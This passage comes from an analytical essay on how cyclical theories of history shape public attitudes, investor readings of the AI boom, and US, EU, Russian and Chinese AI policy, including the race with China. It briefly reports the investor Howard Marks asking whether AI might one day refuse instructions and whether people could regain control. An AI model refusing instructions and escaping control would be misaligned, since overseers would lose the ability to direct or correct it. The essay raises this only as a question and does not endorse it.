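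People can also prepare privately, and how they prepare may matter as much as whether they prepare at all. Someone who expects AI to bring upheaval could press for tests of dangerous systems, or could pay off the mortgage and retrain as an electrician. Both are sensible, but only the tests would make the upheaval less likely. If cyclical theories mainly encourage people to protect their own families, people could prepare a great deal without much changing how companies develop AI.

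### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether presenting AI as part of a historical cycle changes people's attitudes to it. The studies of trends and climate make an effect on expectations plausible, but they provide very little evidence about its size, and even less about any effect on behavior.

The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could give a large, representative sample of adults the same facts about AI in short articles of equal length, with each person reading one version chosen at random:

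1. Facts about AI, with no historical comparison.
2. AI as the latest step in a long line of technical progress.
3. AI as part of a recurring crisis that societies have always come through.
4. AI as part of a recurring crisis that has to run its course.
5. AI as part of a recurring crisis whose outcome depends on what people do.

The version about technical progress is a control. Any story about the past might calm readers, so without this version the researchers couldn't tell whether a calming effect came from the idea of a cycle.

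Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance that AI turns out well over the next 20 years and answer the two separate questions about personal influence and collective choices. They would then get a small bonus, which they could keep, spend on a training course or give to a group that campaigns on AI policy. They could also write to their representative. Acting would take money or time, so these choices would be better evidence than a statement that someone ought to act.

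The combination of answers would distinguish the possible effects:

| Effect of the article | Expected chance of a good outcome | Belief that collective choices matter | Public action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Rises | Little change | Falls |
| Fatalism | Could go either way | Falls | Falls |
| Public preparation | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays the same | Rises |
| Private preparation | Falls or stays the same | Little change | Little change, but more people choose the course |

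The study would need a much larger sample than the climate experiment. If half the people who read only the facts took some public action, it would need about 1,600 people in each group, or nearly 8,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. The researchers should ask the same questions again a month later, because the effect of a single article may have worn off by then.

Reading a short article is also a poor substitute for years of listening to Howe or Jiang. The researchers could therefore pay a random half of another group to listen to a long podcast series on historical cycles, while the other half listened to ordinary history, and follow both for a year. If their views of AI hardly differed at the end, cyclical theories would probably influence the public less than their admirers or critics assume.

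## How investors use cycles to read the AI boom

Investors' use of cyclical theories is easier to observe than the public's because investors have to act on their expectations, and many publish their reasoning, with dates. They seldom publish their trades, so a memo is better evidence of what an investor thinks than of what they have bought.

### From a theory to a position

Burnett, who writes for investors, says the practical value of Perez's theory is that "it gives you a map". An investor works out which phase a technology is in, uses the theory to predict what should come next, and buys or sells accordingly. Burnett warns that the companies that lead during installation rarely lead during deployment, so an investor who gets the phase wrong will probably own the wrong companies.

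Few investors seem to have learned Perez's theory from her book. The satirical newsletter post *Dr. Tokens* says that people who claim to have read it "should be eyed with doubt", and that most know it from blog posts by writers such as Howard Marks, Jerry Neumann, Ben Thompson and Derek Thompson.

In the podcast episode *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, Derek Thompson says that companies always overbuild, and that "what follows is a crash and then a golden age". This omits a step in Perez's theory, in which governments have to reform finance and create demand before the golden age can begin. Perez wrote in 2024 that the technologies for a golden age were there but "the politics are not". An investor who leaves out the politics will be much more complacent than Perez and expect the recovery to happen by itself.

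Ben Thompson defended the boom in *The Benefits of Bubbles* (Stratechery, November 2025). He had no doubt AI was a bubble, since OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion. He expected the bubble to end in a recession and many bankruptcies. But he argued, following Perez, that speculators pay for infrastructure that cautious investors would never build.

A month later Marks (2025), a founder of the investment firm Oaktree, quoted that essay in *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo to clients. He accepted the history but focused on the investors who lost money. Of about 2,000 American car companies, only three survived. Radio was a huge success, yet shares in RCA, the leading radio company, lost 97% of their value after 1929. Marks wrote that bubbles of this kind speed up progress and destroy wealth, and that an investor's job is to avoid being one of the people whose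 wealth is destroyed. He advised a moderate position between investing everything and staying out entirely.

Both men soon had new evidence when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by directing a model and checking its work, improved sharply around the end of 2025. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026), Ben Thompson decided that AI was not a bubble after all. He thought demand for computing would stay ahead of supply, since agents use enormous amounts of it and one person can run many agents. He admitted that his change of mind might be the best evidence of a bubble, because he had always said the danger comes when people stop worrying.

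In *AI Hurtles Ahead*, Marks (2026) was also more impressed by AI, and guessed that people were underestimating it rather than exaggerating it. He then repeated his December advice word for word.

Perez's theory contributed little to either conclusion. It describes changes over decades, so it can't explain why Thompson called AI a bubble in November and not in March; news about demand changed his mind. The other conclusion, a moderate position, fits almost any phase of any cycle.

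### Early or late in the surge?

Investors who use Perez's map also disagree about where AI is on it. Neumann, a retired venture investor, puts AI at the very end of the computing surge. In Colossus in September 2025, he compared AI to container shipping, which began in 1956, late in the age of mass production. The advantages of containers were obvious, so every large shipping line entered the business as soon as it looked workable. Capacity exceeded demand for years, and a price war wiped out the profits. Neumann could find hardly anyone who got rich from containers except Malcom McLean, who founded the first container line, and Daniel Ludwig, who bought shares at $8.50 in 1965 and sold at $50 in 1969. Most of the gains went to companies that shipped goods cheaply, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to their customers.

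Unlike AI, personal computers took the established companies by surprise, which gave Apple time to grow. Neumann therefore advised investors to avoid the companies that build models and to "fish downstream" among the businesses that use them, in fields such as health care and professional services. He said he would change his mind if anyone could build and train a language model on a laptop, because AI might then start a new surge.

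Neumann's advice has been expensive to follow so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month his article appeared and at about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, 14 months later. But he expected a few early investors to do well, as McLean did by selling out in 1969. His forecast is about people who buy later, and it will take years to judge.

Nicolas Colin, a former French Treasury official, also thinks AI intensifies the computing surge rather than starting a new one. He explained his "Late Cycle Investment Theory" on the podcast Hidden Forces (2025).

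In *The AI Bubble Question*, the technology analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) makes a forecast for each view. If AI has started a new surge, a crash is probably two to five years away. If AI is a late part of the computing surge, no general crash is coming, because that surge already had its crash in 2000 and 2008.

Neither forecast follows from Perez's work. If a surge began in 2022 and followed the timing of her first four, its main crash would come in about 2037 at the earliest, not by 2031. Bajarin attributes the no-crash view to her, but Perez agrees only that AI belongs to the computing surge. She still expects a crash before the golden age.

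Bajarin has a better argument about who is paying for the AI boom. In Perez's theory, crashes happen when banks and speculators panic and withdraw their money. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were mostly spending their own profits, and Bajarin thought they could tolerate poor returns for years. He therefore expected falling prices and mergers rather than a sudden stop.

That argument has weakened since January. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom had pushed Google's owner, Alphabet, and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Marks had already noted that Oracle, Meta and Alphabet were selling 30-year bonds to pay for AI, and wondered whether the equipment would stay productive long enough to repay them.

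Other analysts use "early" more narrowly, for the stage of the investment boom. Oxford Economics' *Beginning Of The End Or The End Of The Beginning?* (2026) describes the boom as still at an early stage because profits are growing and margins haven't fallen. This is compatible with Neumann's view that AI comes late in a fifty-year surge.

High margins are also less reassuring during a building boom than at other times. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a $7 billion profit at once, but the buyer spreads its cost over five years and reports only $2 billion of it in the first year. Together they show $5 billion of extra profit that year, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. But companies used much the same accounting during earlier booms, and an economist at Citi Wealth points out that margins shrank in those booms.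 So the high margins are still some evidence that this boom is sounder.

### Dalio's warning

The investor Jeremy Grantham calls AI a "bubble within a bubble". He thinks American shares were already far too expensive in 2021, and that the arrival of ChatGPT interrupted the fall that began in 2022. In an interview released on 30 July 2026, Ray Dalio agreed with Grantham that this was the biggest investment bubble in American history (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). He saw "classic signs" of a bubble like those of 1929 and 2000.

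Dalio doesn't think that AI is a fad. Electric light, cars and radio were as good as people in the 1920s hoped, and the shares still crashed. A Chinese transcript of the interview, published with an article by 董静, in *达利欧重大判断*, sets out how he thinks it happens:

1. People are sure that a new technology will succeed, so they stop paying attention to the price of the shares. Some of them borrow to buy.
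2. Rising prices make them richer on paper, which lets them borrow more.
3. Something forces them to find cash, such as higher interest rates, a new tax or a debt that falls due.
4. They sell, prices drop, and other borrowers have to sell too.
5. People who have lost money spend less, other people's incomes fall, and a recession usually follows.

The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, gave the example of borrowing $50 against a share worth $100. If the price falls to $25, he can sell the share and still owe $25.

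Dalio also worries about new shares, because a company can raise $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion and create a billionaire without a billion dollars changing hands. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its offering on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so buyers paid cash for roughly 5% of the company, the same share as in Dalio's example. The price rose 17% on the first day, which added about $250 billion to the owners' wealth on paper, three times as much as the offering had raised.

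In September, Dalio said that AI will be both one of the greatest forces for productivity and a bubble with "devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). Both can be true, as they were of the internet, which changed the world despite the dot-com crash. But Dalio didn't say when AI shares would fall or by how much, so almost any future slump could count as confirming his prediction.

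Dalio's investment advice depends more on the Big Cycle than on the bubble. He called cash the worst investment over the long run, because inflation erodes its value, and suggested keeping 5% to 15% of a portfolio in assets such as gold. He believes that a cycle of about 80 years, which began in 1945, is nearly over and that governments can't pay their bills. An investor who feared only a stock market crash, when many people need cash at once, would have much less reason to prefer gold.

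The market has not crashed since the interview. SpaceX went public in June and was trading below its offer price by August. Anthropic's shares also fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they had climbed to about 45% above it, according to Fortune. In August, observers had expected Anthropic to be worth close to $1 trillion.

Investors have absorbed the largest share offering on record, which counts slightly against the idea that new shares would quickly burst the bubble. More shares may still reach the market, because OpenAI has yet to list and early shareholders usually can't sell until some months after a listing. Four months is also a short time in which to judge a warning like this. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the dot-com peak.

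### How large the boom is

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

The effect on the American economy is smaller than these sums suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his earlier calculation that, excluding data centres and related technology, the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Subtracting one kind of spending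 from GDP doesn't show what would have happened without it, partly because the United States imports much of the equipment, so this figure doesn't establish that AI was holding up the whole economy.

A crash could cancel that gain. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, considers a fall in share prices from 40 times earnings to 30, which would cost households about $10 trillion. If they cut spending by two cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion less, or about 0.65% of GDP. By the same method, a fall twice as large would reduce spending by about 1.3% of GDP, not counting lost construction work. That might cause a recession, but one far less severe than the Depression. However, the method leaves out forced sales by people in debt, which are the main part of Dalio's account.

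The direct losses from a crash would fall mostly on the rich. Pringle cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in mid-2026 the top 0.1% of American households owned $16.15 trillion in shares and funds, while the bottom half owned $0.37 trillion. Most other people would feel a crash through their jobs.

### What a bust would leave behind

The argument that a bubble can be productive depends on what remains after it bursts. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt, and later internet companies used the fibre very cheaply. According to Bajarin, fibre that seemed wildly excessive in 2001 was fully in use by 2010.

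AI chips would not stay useful through nine idle years. Most of the big cloud companies write them off over five years, and Ben Thompson thinks even that may be too long, because better chips replace them. Microsoft's finance chief expects the buildings and power supply to last 15 to 20 years. The table shows how much of each asset's life would remain if it stood idle after a crash, using round figures of 25 years for fibre and 50 for a railway line.

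| Asset | Assumed life | Left after 2 idle years | Left after 9 idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5 years | 60% | None |
| Data-centre buildings and power | 15–20 years | 87–90% | 40–55% |
| Optical fibre | 25 years | 92% | 64% |
| Railway line | 50 years | 96% | 82% |

The comparison with fibre therefore holds for chips only if demand recovers within a couple of years. Railways remained after a country stopped building them, but few of a company's chips would be worth running five years after it stopped buying them.

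Thompson accepts this and hopes the boom will leave behind chip factories and power stations. A shortage of power was already holding back new data centres when he wrote, and cheap electricity would be useful even if AI disappointed. He is probably right that cheap electricity would be the best thing to inherit from a bust, but a huge amount of the money has gone on chips instead.

Bubbles can also leave knowledge behind. Thompson takes this idea from *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who argue that a bubble gets many people working on related problems at once. While competing with the browser company Netscape, Microsoft invented a way for a web page to update without reloading. This later let people do their office work in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's dominance of computing. Something similar could happen with AI, because training methods don't wear out and a downloaded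 model costs almost nothing to keep.

Hobart and Huber distinguish "inflection" bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different, from "mean-reversion" bubbles such as the one in subprime mortgages, which leave little of value. The distinction is less useful to investors than to historians, because investors can be just as sure of a new technology that later fails. This matters less with AI, since hardly anyone now doubts that it works.

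A bubble can also leave something useful behind and still not have been worth having. Without the mania, companies would presumably have laid the fibre later and wasted less money, so the years gained have to be weighed against the waste and the recession. Marks thinks patient investors might have taken decades to build what a bubble builds in a few years, but neither he nor Thompson tries to make that comparison.

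### Risks that investors don't price

In the investors' version of Perez's model, the worst outcome is a crash followed by a recovery. It doesn't account for people losing control of AI systems, someone using AI to make a weapon, or a small group gaining power that nobody can take away.

In his February memo, Marks asks whether AI might one day refuse to follow instructions and whether people could regain control if it did, but these questions play no part in his investment advice. Similarly, in December he found the outlook for jobs "terrifying" but discussed it in a postscript that he said had nothing to do with the financial markets.

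This separation is logical. Suppose a catastrophe that makes every investment worthless has probability *q*. Otherwise, chip shares return *a* and gold returns *b*. Their expected returns are (1 − *q*)*a* and (1 − *q*)*b*, so if *a* is larger than *b*, chip shares are the better choice whatever *q* is. The danger might affect how much people save, but it doesn't help them choose between investments. High share prices are therefore very weak evidence that investors think AI is safe.

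Misuse is different, because a company's shareholders could lose money if courts or governments made the company pay for the harm. But much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in it.

Concentration of power may even raise share prices, since a company that dominated AI permanently could be a superb investment even if it was a disaster for everyone else. Marks and Neumann both ask who will make the profits. Marks asks whether one or two companies will be able to "charge dearly" for AI, and Neumann expects only a few AI companies to survive, owned by the largest technology firms.

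Investors can fairly reply that nobody asks them to price these things. Marks was writing to clients who wanted investment advice. A fund manager who sold everything for fear of human extinction would serve them badly without making extinction any less likely. Safety rules are a job for governments and AI companies.

This is a good defence of a memo to clients, but a weaker defence of the productive-bubble argument, which is about what is good for society. Hobart and Huber praise bubbles because they squeeze many years of progress into a few. If researchers need time to learn how to control advanced AI, that speed is a drawback to weigh along with the bankruptcies and the unused chips.

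## Cyclical ideas in government and AI policy

Investors can leave the dangers of AI to governments, so it matters whether people in government believe in cycles of history and act on that belief. A speech or a film can show that an official believes a cyclical theory, but it is much harder to show that the theory influenced a decision, because an official who quotes it may have decided for other reasons. A historian would need evidence that the decision would have been different without the theory.

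| Who | Best evidence that the idea reached them | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's chief strategist in 2017 | His own film, speeches and interviews | Plausible |
| The European Commission | An expert report, written for it, that uses Perez's theory | Plausible |
| Sergei Glazyev, an adviser to Vladimir Putin until 2019 | His own books and proposals | The government didn't adopt his main proposals |
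| China's leaders | Speeches about a new technological revolution | Probable, but the idea isn't clearly cyclical |
| Trump, who postponed an order on AI in May 2026 | His stated reason, America's lead over China | Shown, if he meant it, but a race is not a cycle |

### The Fourth Turning in Washington

Strauss and Howe had admirers in both parties long before Bannon became famous. Al Gore, who had been at Harvard with Strauss, sent their first book to every member of Congress. In *Steve Bannon got his worldview from my book* (Valley News, 2017), Howe recalls that the biggest partisan fans of *The Fourth Turning* were initially Democrats, who liked its forecast of community-minded Millennials.

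Strauss also tried to turn the theory into a political programme. In March 1993 he gathered young Washington figures from Generation X for a weekend, hoping they would write the kind of pragmatic, "post-partisan" manifesto he thought suited their generation. One participant describes the weekend in History News Network's *The Crackpot Theories of Stephen Bannon's Favorite Authors*. Although they were close in age, the liberals and conservatives rejected each other's proposals. Only some of the group signed the final document, and people soon forgot it.

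Bannon's belief in the theory is well documented. He wrote and directed *Generation Zero* (2010), a documentary that explains the 2008 financial crisis as the start of a Fourth Turning. According to HuffPost, he dated the start of the Turning to 18 September 2008, when the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve asked Congress to rescue the banks. While filming, he pressed the historian David Kaiser to say that this Crisis would bring a war at least as big as the Second World War, but Kaiser wouldn't. In 2016 Bannon said the United States would go to war in the South China Sea in five to ten years. The ten years are almost over, and no such war has begun.

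Two statements Bannon made in early 2017 connect the theory to White House actions. After Trump restricted travel from seven mostly Muslim countries, Bannon wrote that people were witnessing "the birth of a new political order" (Kaiser, *What's Next for Steve Bannon and the Crisis in American Life*, 2017). He also told the *New York Times* that everything Trump was doing was "to get ahead of or stop any potential crisis" (Axios, *The Bannon canon*, 2017).

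The second statement is the closest to an admission of influence, but it fits the theory badly. Bannon himself dated the start of the Crisis to 2008, and in Strauss and Howe's scheme nobody can stop a Crisis once it has begun. The travel order can also be explained without the theory. In December 2015, eight months before Bannon joined his campaign, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country.

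The theory also doesn't determine which policies a believer should choose. Kaiser wrote that nothing in it favoured a right-wing outcome, and he had expected Barack Obama to use the Crisis to revive the New Deal. Bannon wanted nearly the opposite, the "deconstruction of the administrative state". Knyphausen (2026), in *When Prophecy Becomes Policy*, argues that Bannon turned a forecast into a programme, but Bannon must have got most of that programme elsewhere. Strauss and Howe could give him a sense of urgency and a reason to think that the old institutions were finished anyway.

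In a more troubling passage of his article, Howe wrote that if no urgent threat arises, leaders in a Fourth Turning will find one and "may even fabricate one". He was describing what leaders do, but a leader who believed him could take it as advice.

### Bannon against the AI companies

Bannon is now one of the best-known opponents of rapid AI development on the American right. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, an interview from around the end of 2025, he calls AI "the central issue of our time" and the most important thing in the history of the human species, and says "we are summoning the demon". Calling AI the most important thing in human history is odd for a believer in 80-year cycles, since an event that happens once in the history of a species has no counterpart in earlier cycles.

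Some others share Steve Bannon's opposition to accelerating AI. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) describes four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI, three of them united against the one that wants to accelerate it. In December 2025, an industry-friendly campaign urged Congress to ban state laws on AI. The campaign failed, which *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) attributes partly to Bannon's opposition.

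So Bannon probably affected a decision about AI, but it's much less clear that Strauss and Howe's ideas did. The reasons he gave Blaze Media were religious and populist. He asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican critic, attacks AI on behalf of the working man without using any theory of turnings.

### Perez's advice to Europe

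Perez has had more success getting her theory into official publications. The European Commission set up an expert group, chaired by Perez, to help define its policy on research and green growth. In *Changing gear in R&I*, Perez, Vellinga and colleagues (2016) told the Commission that "we are at the onset of a historically recurring transformation". They compared the situation with the 1930s and considered the fear of lasting unemployment misguided, because a great boom had followed. They urged the EU to align its regulation, taxes, public investment and training with green growth, and to give cities and regions more power.

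The comparison is less comforting than it sounds because, as they mention, the slump of the 1930s ended in a terrible war. EU unemployment fell from about 9% in 2016 to about 6% in 2024, but it did so without the boom or most of the reforms happening first.

The EU later adopted a large green programme, the European Green Deal of 2019. This may not have been due to Perez, since the expert group itself counted 65 countries that had already begun green economic strategies, and governments had just agreed the Paris climate accord. The report also carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views. The Commission clearly wanted to hear from Perez, and her website lists a 2022 talk for the EU's Cohesion Forum on why that was "precisely the moment to change". The invitation is good evidence that she had access, but nobody has identified an EU decision that would have been different without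 her.

### Long waves in Moscow and Beijing

Sergei Glazyev advised Putin on Eurasian economic integration from 2012 to 2019, and his economics is based largely on Kondratiev's theory of long waves. He argues that each wave depends on a group of related technologies, and that a country can catch up by investing in the next group before the leading countries are committed to it. He expected nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology to drive the sixth wave. He therefore wanted Russia's central bank to lend cheaply to chosen industries and the state to restrict the flow of money abroad.

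In 2015 Glazyev put proposals of this kind to a commission of Russia's Security Council. The Kremlin's spokesman treated them as Glazyev's personal views, and the central bank kept its floating rouble and its inflation target. Russia did impose capital controls in 2022, but to protect the rouble from sanctions.

Glazyev also believes that a declining world power starts wars to keep its position, and he has explained the conflict over Ukraine that way, which suits the Kremlin. But Putin's own essay on Ukraine, published seven months before the 2022 invasion, was about the shared history of Russians and Ukrainians and did not discuss long waves.

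The analyst Zhou Jintao, chief economist of a large brokerage, made the Kondratiev wave famous among ordinary investors in China. He said that getting rich depends on the wave, and told younger people that their first great chance to buy would come in 2019. He died in 2016, and his talks have circulated online ever since. The wave's popularity among investors is very little evidence of the Politburo's views.

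Chinese leaders use language about technology that sounds cyclical, but Xi Jinping's argument is closer to a theory of stages, as one would expect from the leader of a Marxist party. Officials often refer to a "new round" of technological revolution, which implies earlier rounds, and in 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology leading this one. He argues that China fell behind by missing earlier industrial revolutions and must not miss the current one. Since 2017 he has also spoken of "changes unseen in a century". That phrase recalls the nineteenth-century statesman Li Hongzhang, who stressed the novelty of the Western powers' arrival by calling it the greatest change in three thousand years.

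China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An official who thinks of AI this way will want factories and hospitals to adopt it quickly. It is hard to say whether the comparison shaped the policy or is only used to promote it, since a government with an ageing workforce already has reason enough to want automation.

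### How fear of a power transition encourages racing

Power transition theory, which links war to a challenger catching up with the leading state, reached a much wider public through the political scientist Graham Allison. He called the danger the "Thucydides trap" and counted 16 historical cases, 12 of which ended in war. In a 2015 speech in Seattle, Chinese President Xi Jinping denied that any such trap exists, but warned that great powers might create one for themselves through repeated strategic miscalculation.

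If the transition to a new leading power were fated, the current leader would have no reason to race. It would do better to bargain early, while it was still stronger. Racing makes sense only for a leader who thinks the transition can be stopped, and AI gives some hope of stopping it. Many people in Washington believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage. They expect the winner to end the cycle in which, according to cyclical theorists, every leading country is eventually replaced.

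The value a country puts on coming second then becomes crucial. Suppose winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe that ruins both countries is worth 0. The other numbers are also invented:

- If neither country races, each has an even chance of coming first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%.
- If one races, it has a 70% chance of coming first, and the risk is 10%.
- If both race, the chances are even again, and the risk is 15%.

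| Expected value | If second place is worth 0 | If second place is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 47.5 each | 85.5 each |
| One races | 63 for the racer, 27 for the other | 84.6 for the racer, 77.4 for the other |
| Both race | 42.5 each | 76.5 each |

When second place is worthless, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. When second place is worth 80, each does better by holding back. The switch comes at about 76. The two columns assume the same technology and differ only in what the countries believe about losing.

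American officials often talk as if the first column described their situation. Ferguson quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to make sure state laws did not obstruct the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In May, Anthropic urged the government to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by tightening export controls.

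The clearest case of influence on a decision came the same month. Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary system in which federal agencies would review advanced models before release. He postponed the signing on 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version. Trump's stated reason was unusually direct, but *Politico* attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, so the race with China may have been a public justification for doing what Sacks wanted.

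The belief that America must win the AI race with China doesn't settle whether to sell China chips. Joe Biden's officials restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 to help America win. Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia have argued that America wins by selling chips to China, so that Chinese AI runs on American technology.

### Who promoted the race?

Transformer argues that AI companies did much to create this belief. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that his company needed billions in public money because China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill on safety testing, saying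 it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on Trump's 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every request, including looser copyright rules.

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also finds that the most vocal believers in a decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money.

People with an interest in a claim can still be right about it, and the critics have connections of their own. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder also paid for research centres whose ideas shaped Biden's export controls. If anything, this connection makes its criticism of those ideas more credible.

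China's behaviour is better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than anyone's motives are. Its most detailed AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The state also hasn't gathered its computing power into one place, as a serious national attempt would require. Some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and a government can change its mind or keep a secret. On this evidence, though, the two governments were not competing for the same goal in early 2026.

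Graylin adds that America's lead in frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, despite the export controls. The shrinking lead is evidence against a permanent advantage, although it might have disappeared altogether without the controls. He proposes that America and China think of themselves as playing a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. He thinks America is chasing superintelligence by itself while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. The comparison assumes that one country can't catch the stag alone, and people who fear losing the race reject that assumption.

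The belief could also be self-fulfilling. An American researcher was in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump's plan came out. The plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in the city said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes how a race could start between countries with different goals.

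### Waiting for the crash or reforming now

Perez's theory could support either delaying AI reform or pursuing it immediately. In her sequence, finance is powerful before the crash and reform comes after it, so a legislator might wait until the crash has weakened the opposition. But a legislator who thinks the turning point has already arrived should act at once.

Perez wants governments to act now, but her advice to them depends heavily on whether the computing revolution is at its turning point, already in deployment or exhausted. On the page for her current research project, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, she lists this among the questions she still has to research.

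No government paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to recommend waiting for a crash, though a politician could prefer to wait without publishing that view. Some history supports waiting. Ferguson mentions that the American securities industry accepted regulation after the crash of 1929, and that every nuclear utility in the country joined a new safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In another of his examples, which didn't depend on a crash, a private testing company called Underwriters Laboratories made safety certification practically compulsory in the 1890s by getting its standards into building codes, insurance policies and shops' buying rules.

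In the first two cases, the new rules dealt with whatever had just gone wrong. A collapse in AI shares would therefore probably lead to rules about borrowing and disclosure. It wouldn't give legislators much reason to require tests for models that could help someone make a weapon, so holding back such a law until the bubble bursts may not help it pass.

### Applied history as an alternative

Ferguson, who rejects the idea that empires have a life cycle, practises what he and others call applied history. Applied historians compare a present decision with particular past cases, looking for both similarities and differences. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials the method at Harvard, recommended in 1986 that people list both before trusting an analogy.

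In his June 2026 paper, Ferguson compares the AI race between America and China with the early nuclear arms race. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. In 2026 it had a similar lead in cyberattack, because Anthropic's model Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software and China had nothing as good.
2. Harry Truman's government showed great restraint during its monopoly. Ferguson sees much less restraint in Washington now, so China has good reason to fear an attack and might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, before one happens.
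3. The Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up. China needs limits now, because it is behind and exposed.
4. The two countries should therefore negotiate AI arms control soon, and agree to stop models as dangerous as Mythos from spreading.

The third step is the weakest. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, but it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and built its own bomb. A country that is behind may fear that an agreement will keep it behind. Ferguson could reply that Stalin had less to fear from Truman than Xi has from Trump, but then the case for early talks would depend on a judgment about the leaders' characters.

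Verification is another difference. Inspectors can count missiles, but Graylin points out that software and know-how are almost impossible to secure. Inspectors might be able to count advanced chips instead.

Ferguson himself calls the nuclear analogy imperfect, and this openness is the main advantage of his method. A reader can reject one comparison and keep the others. For example, dropping his paper's comparison of the leading AI companies to the five mafia families of *The Godfather* wouldn't affect what he says about China. In a cyclical theory, by contrast, removing one Crisis from the list changes the length of the cycle and the date of the next Crisis.

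But applied historians still have to choose their cases, so they face the reference-class problem too. People can also draw different lessons from the same case. Graylin cites America's four-year nuclear monopoly as proof that such leads don't last, while Ferguson cites it to show how dangerous the years during such a lead can be.

Ferguson, too, relies partly on a general law. One of his reasons for restraint is "Ferguson's Law", which predicts that any great power will decline if it spends more on debt interest than on defence, as America has since 2024. Like the better cyclical theories, the law specifies a condition rather than a date, and it needs the same testing against countries that met the condition and recovered.

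He also thinks a crisis over Taiwan is much closer than most experts assume, and that people are wrong to expect Xi to wait for the island's election in January 2028. He gives no probability for this forecast, but readers will be able to check it in a little over a year.
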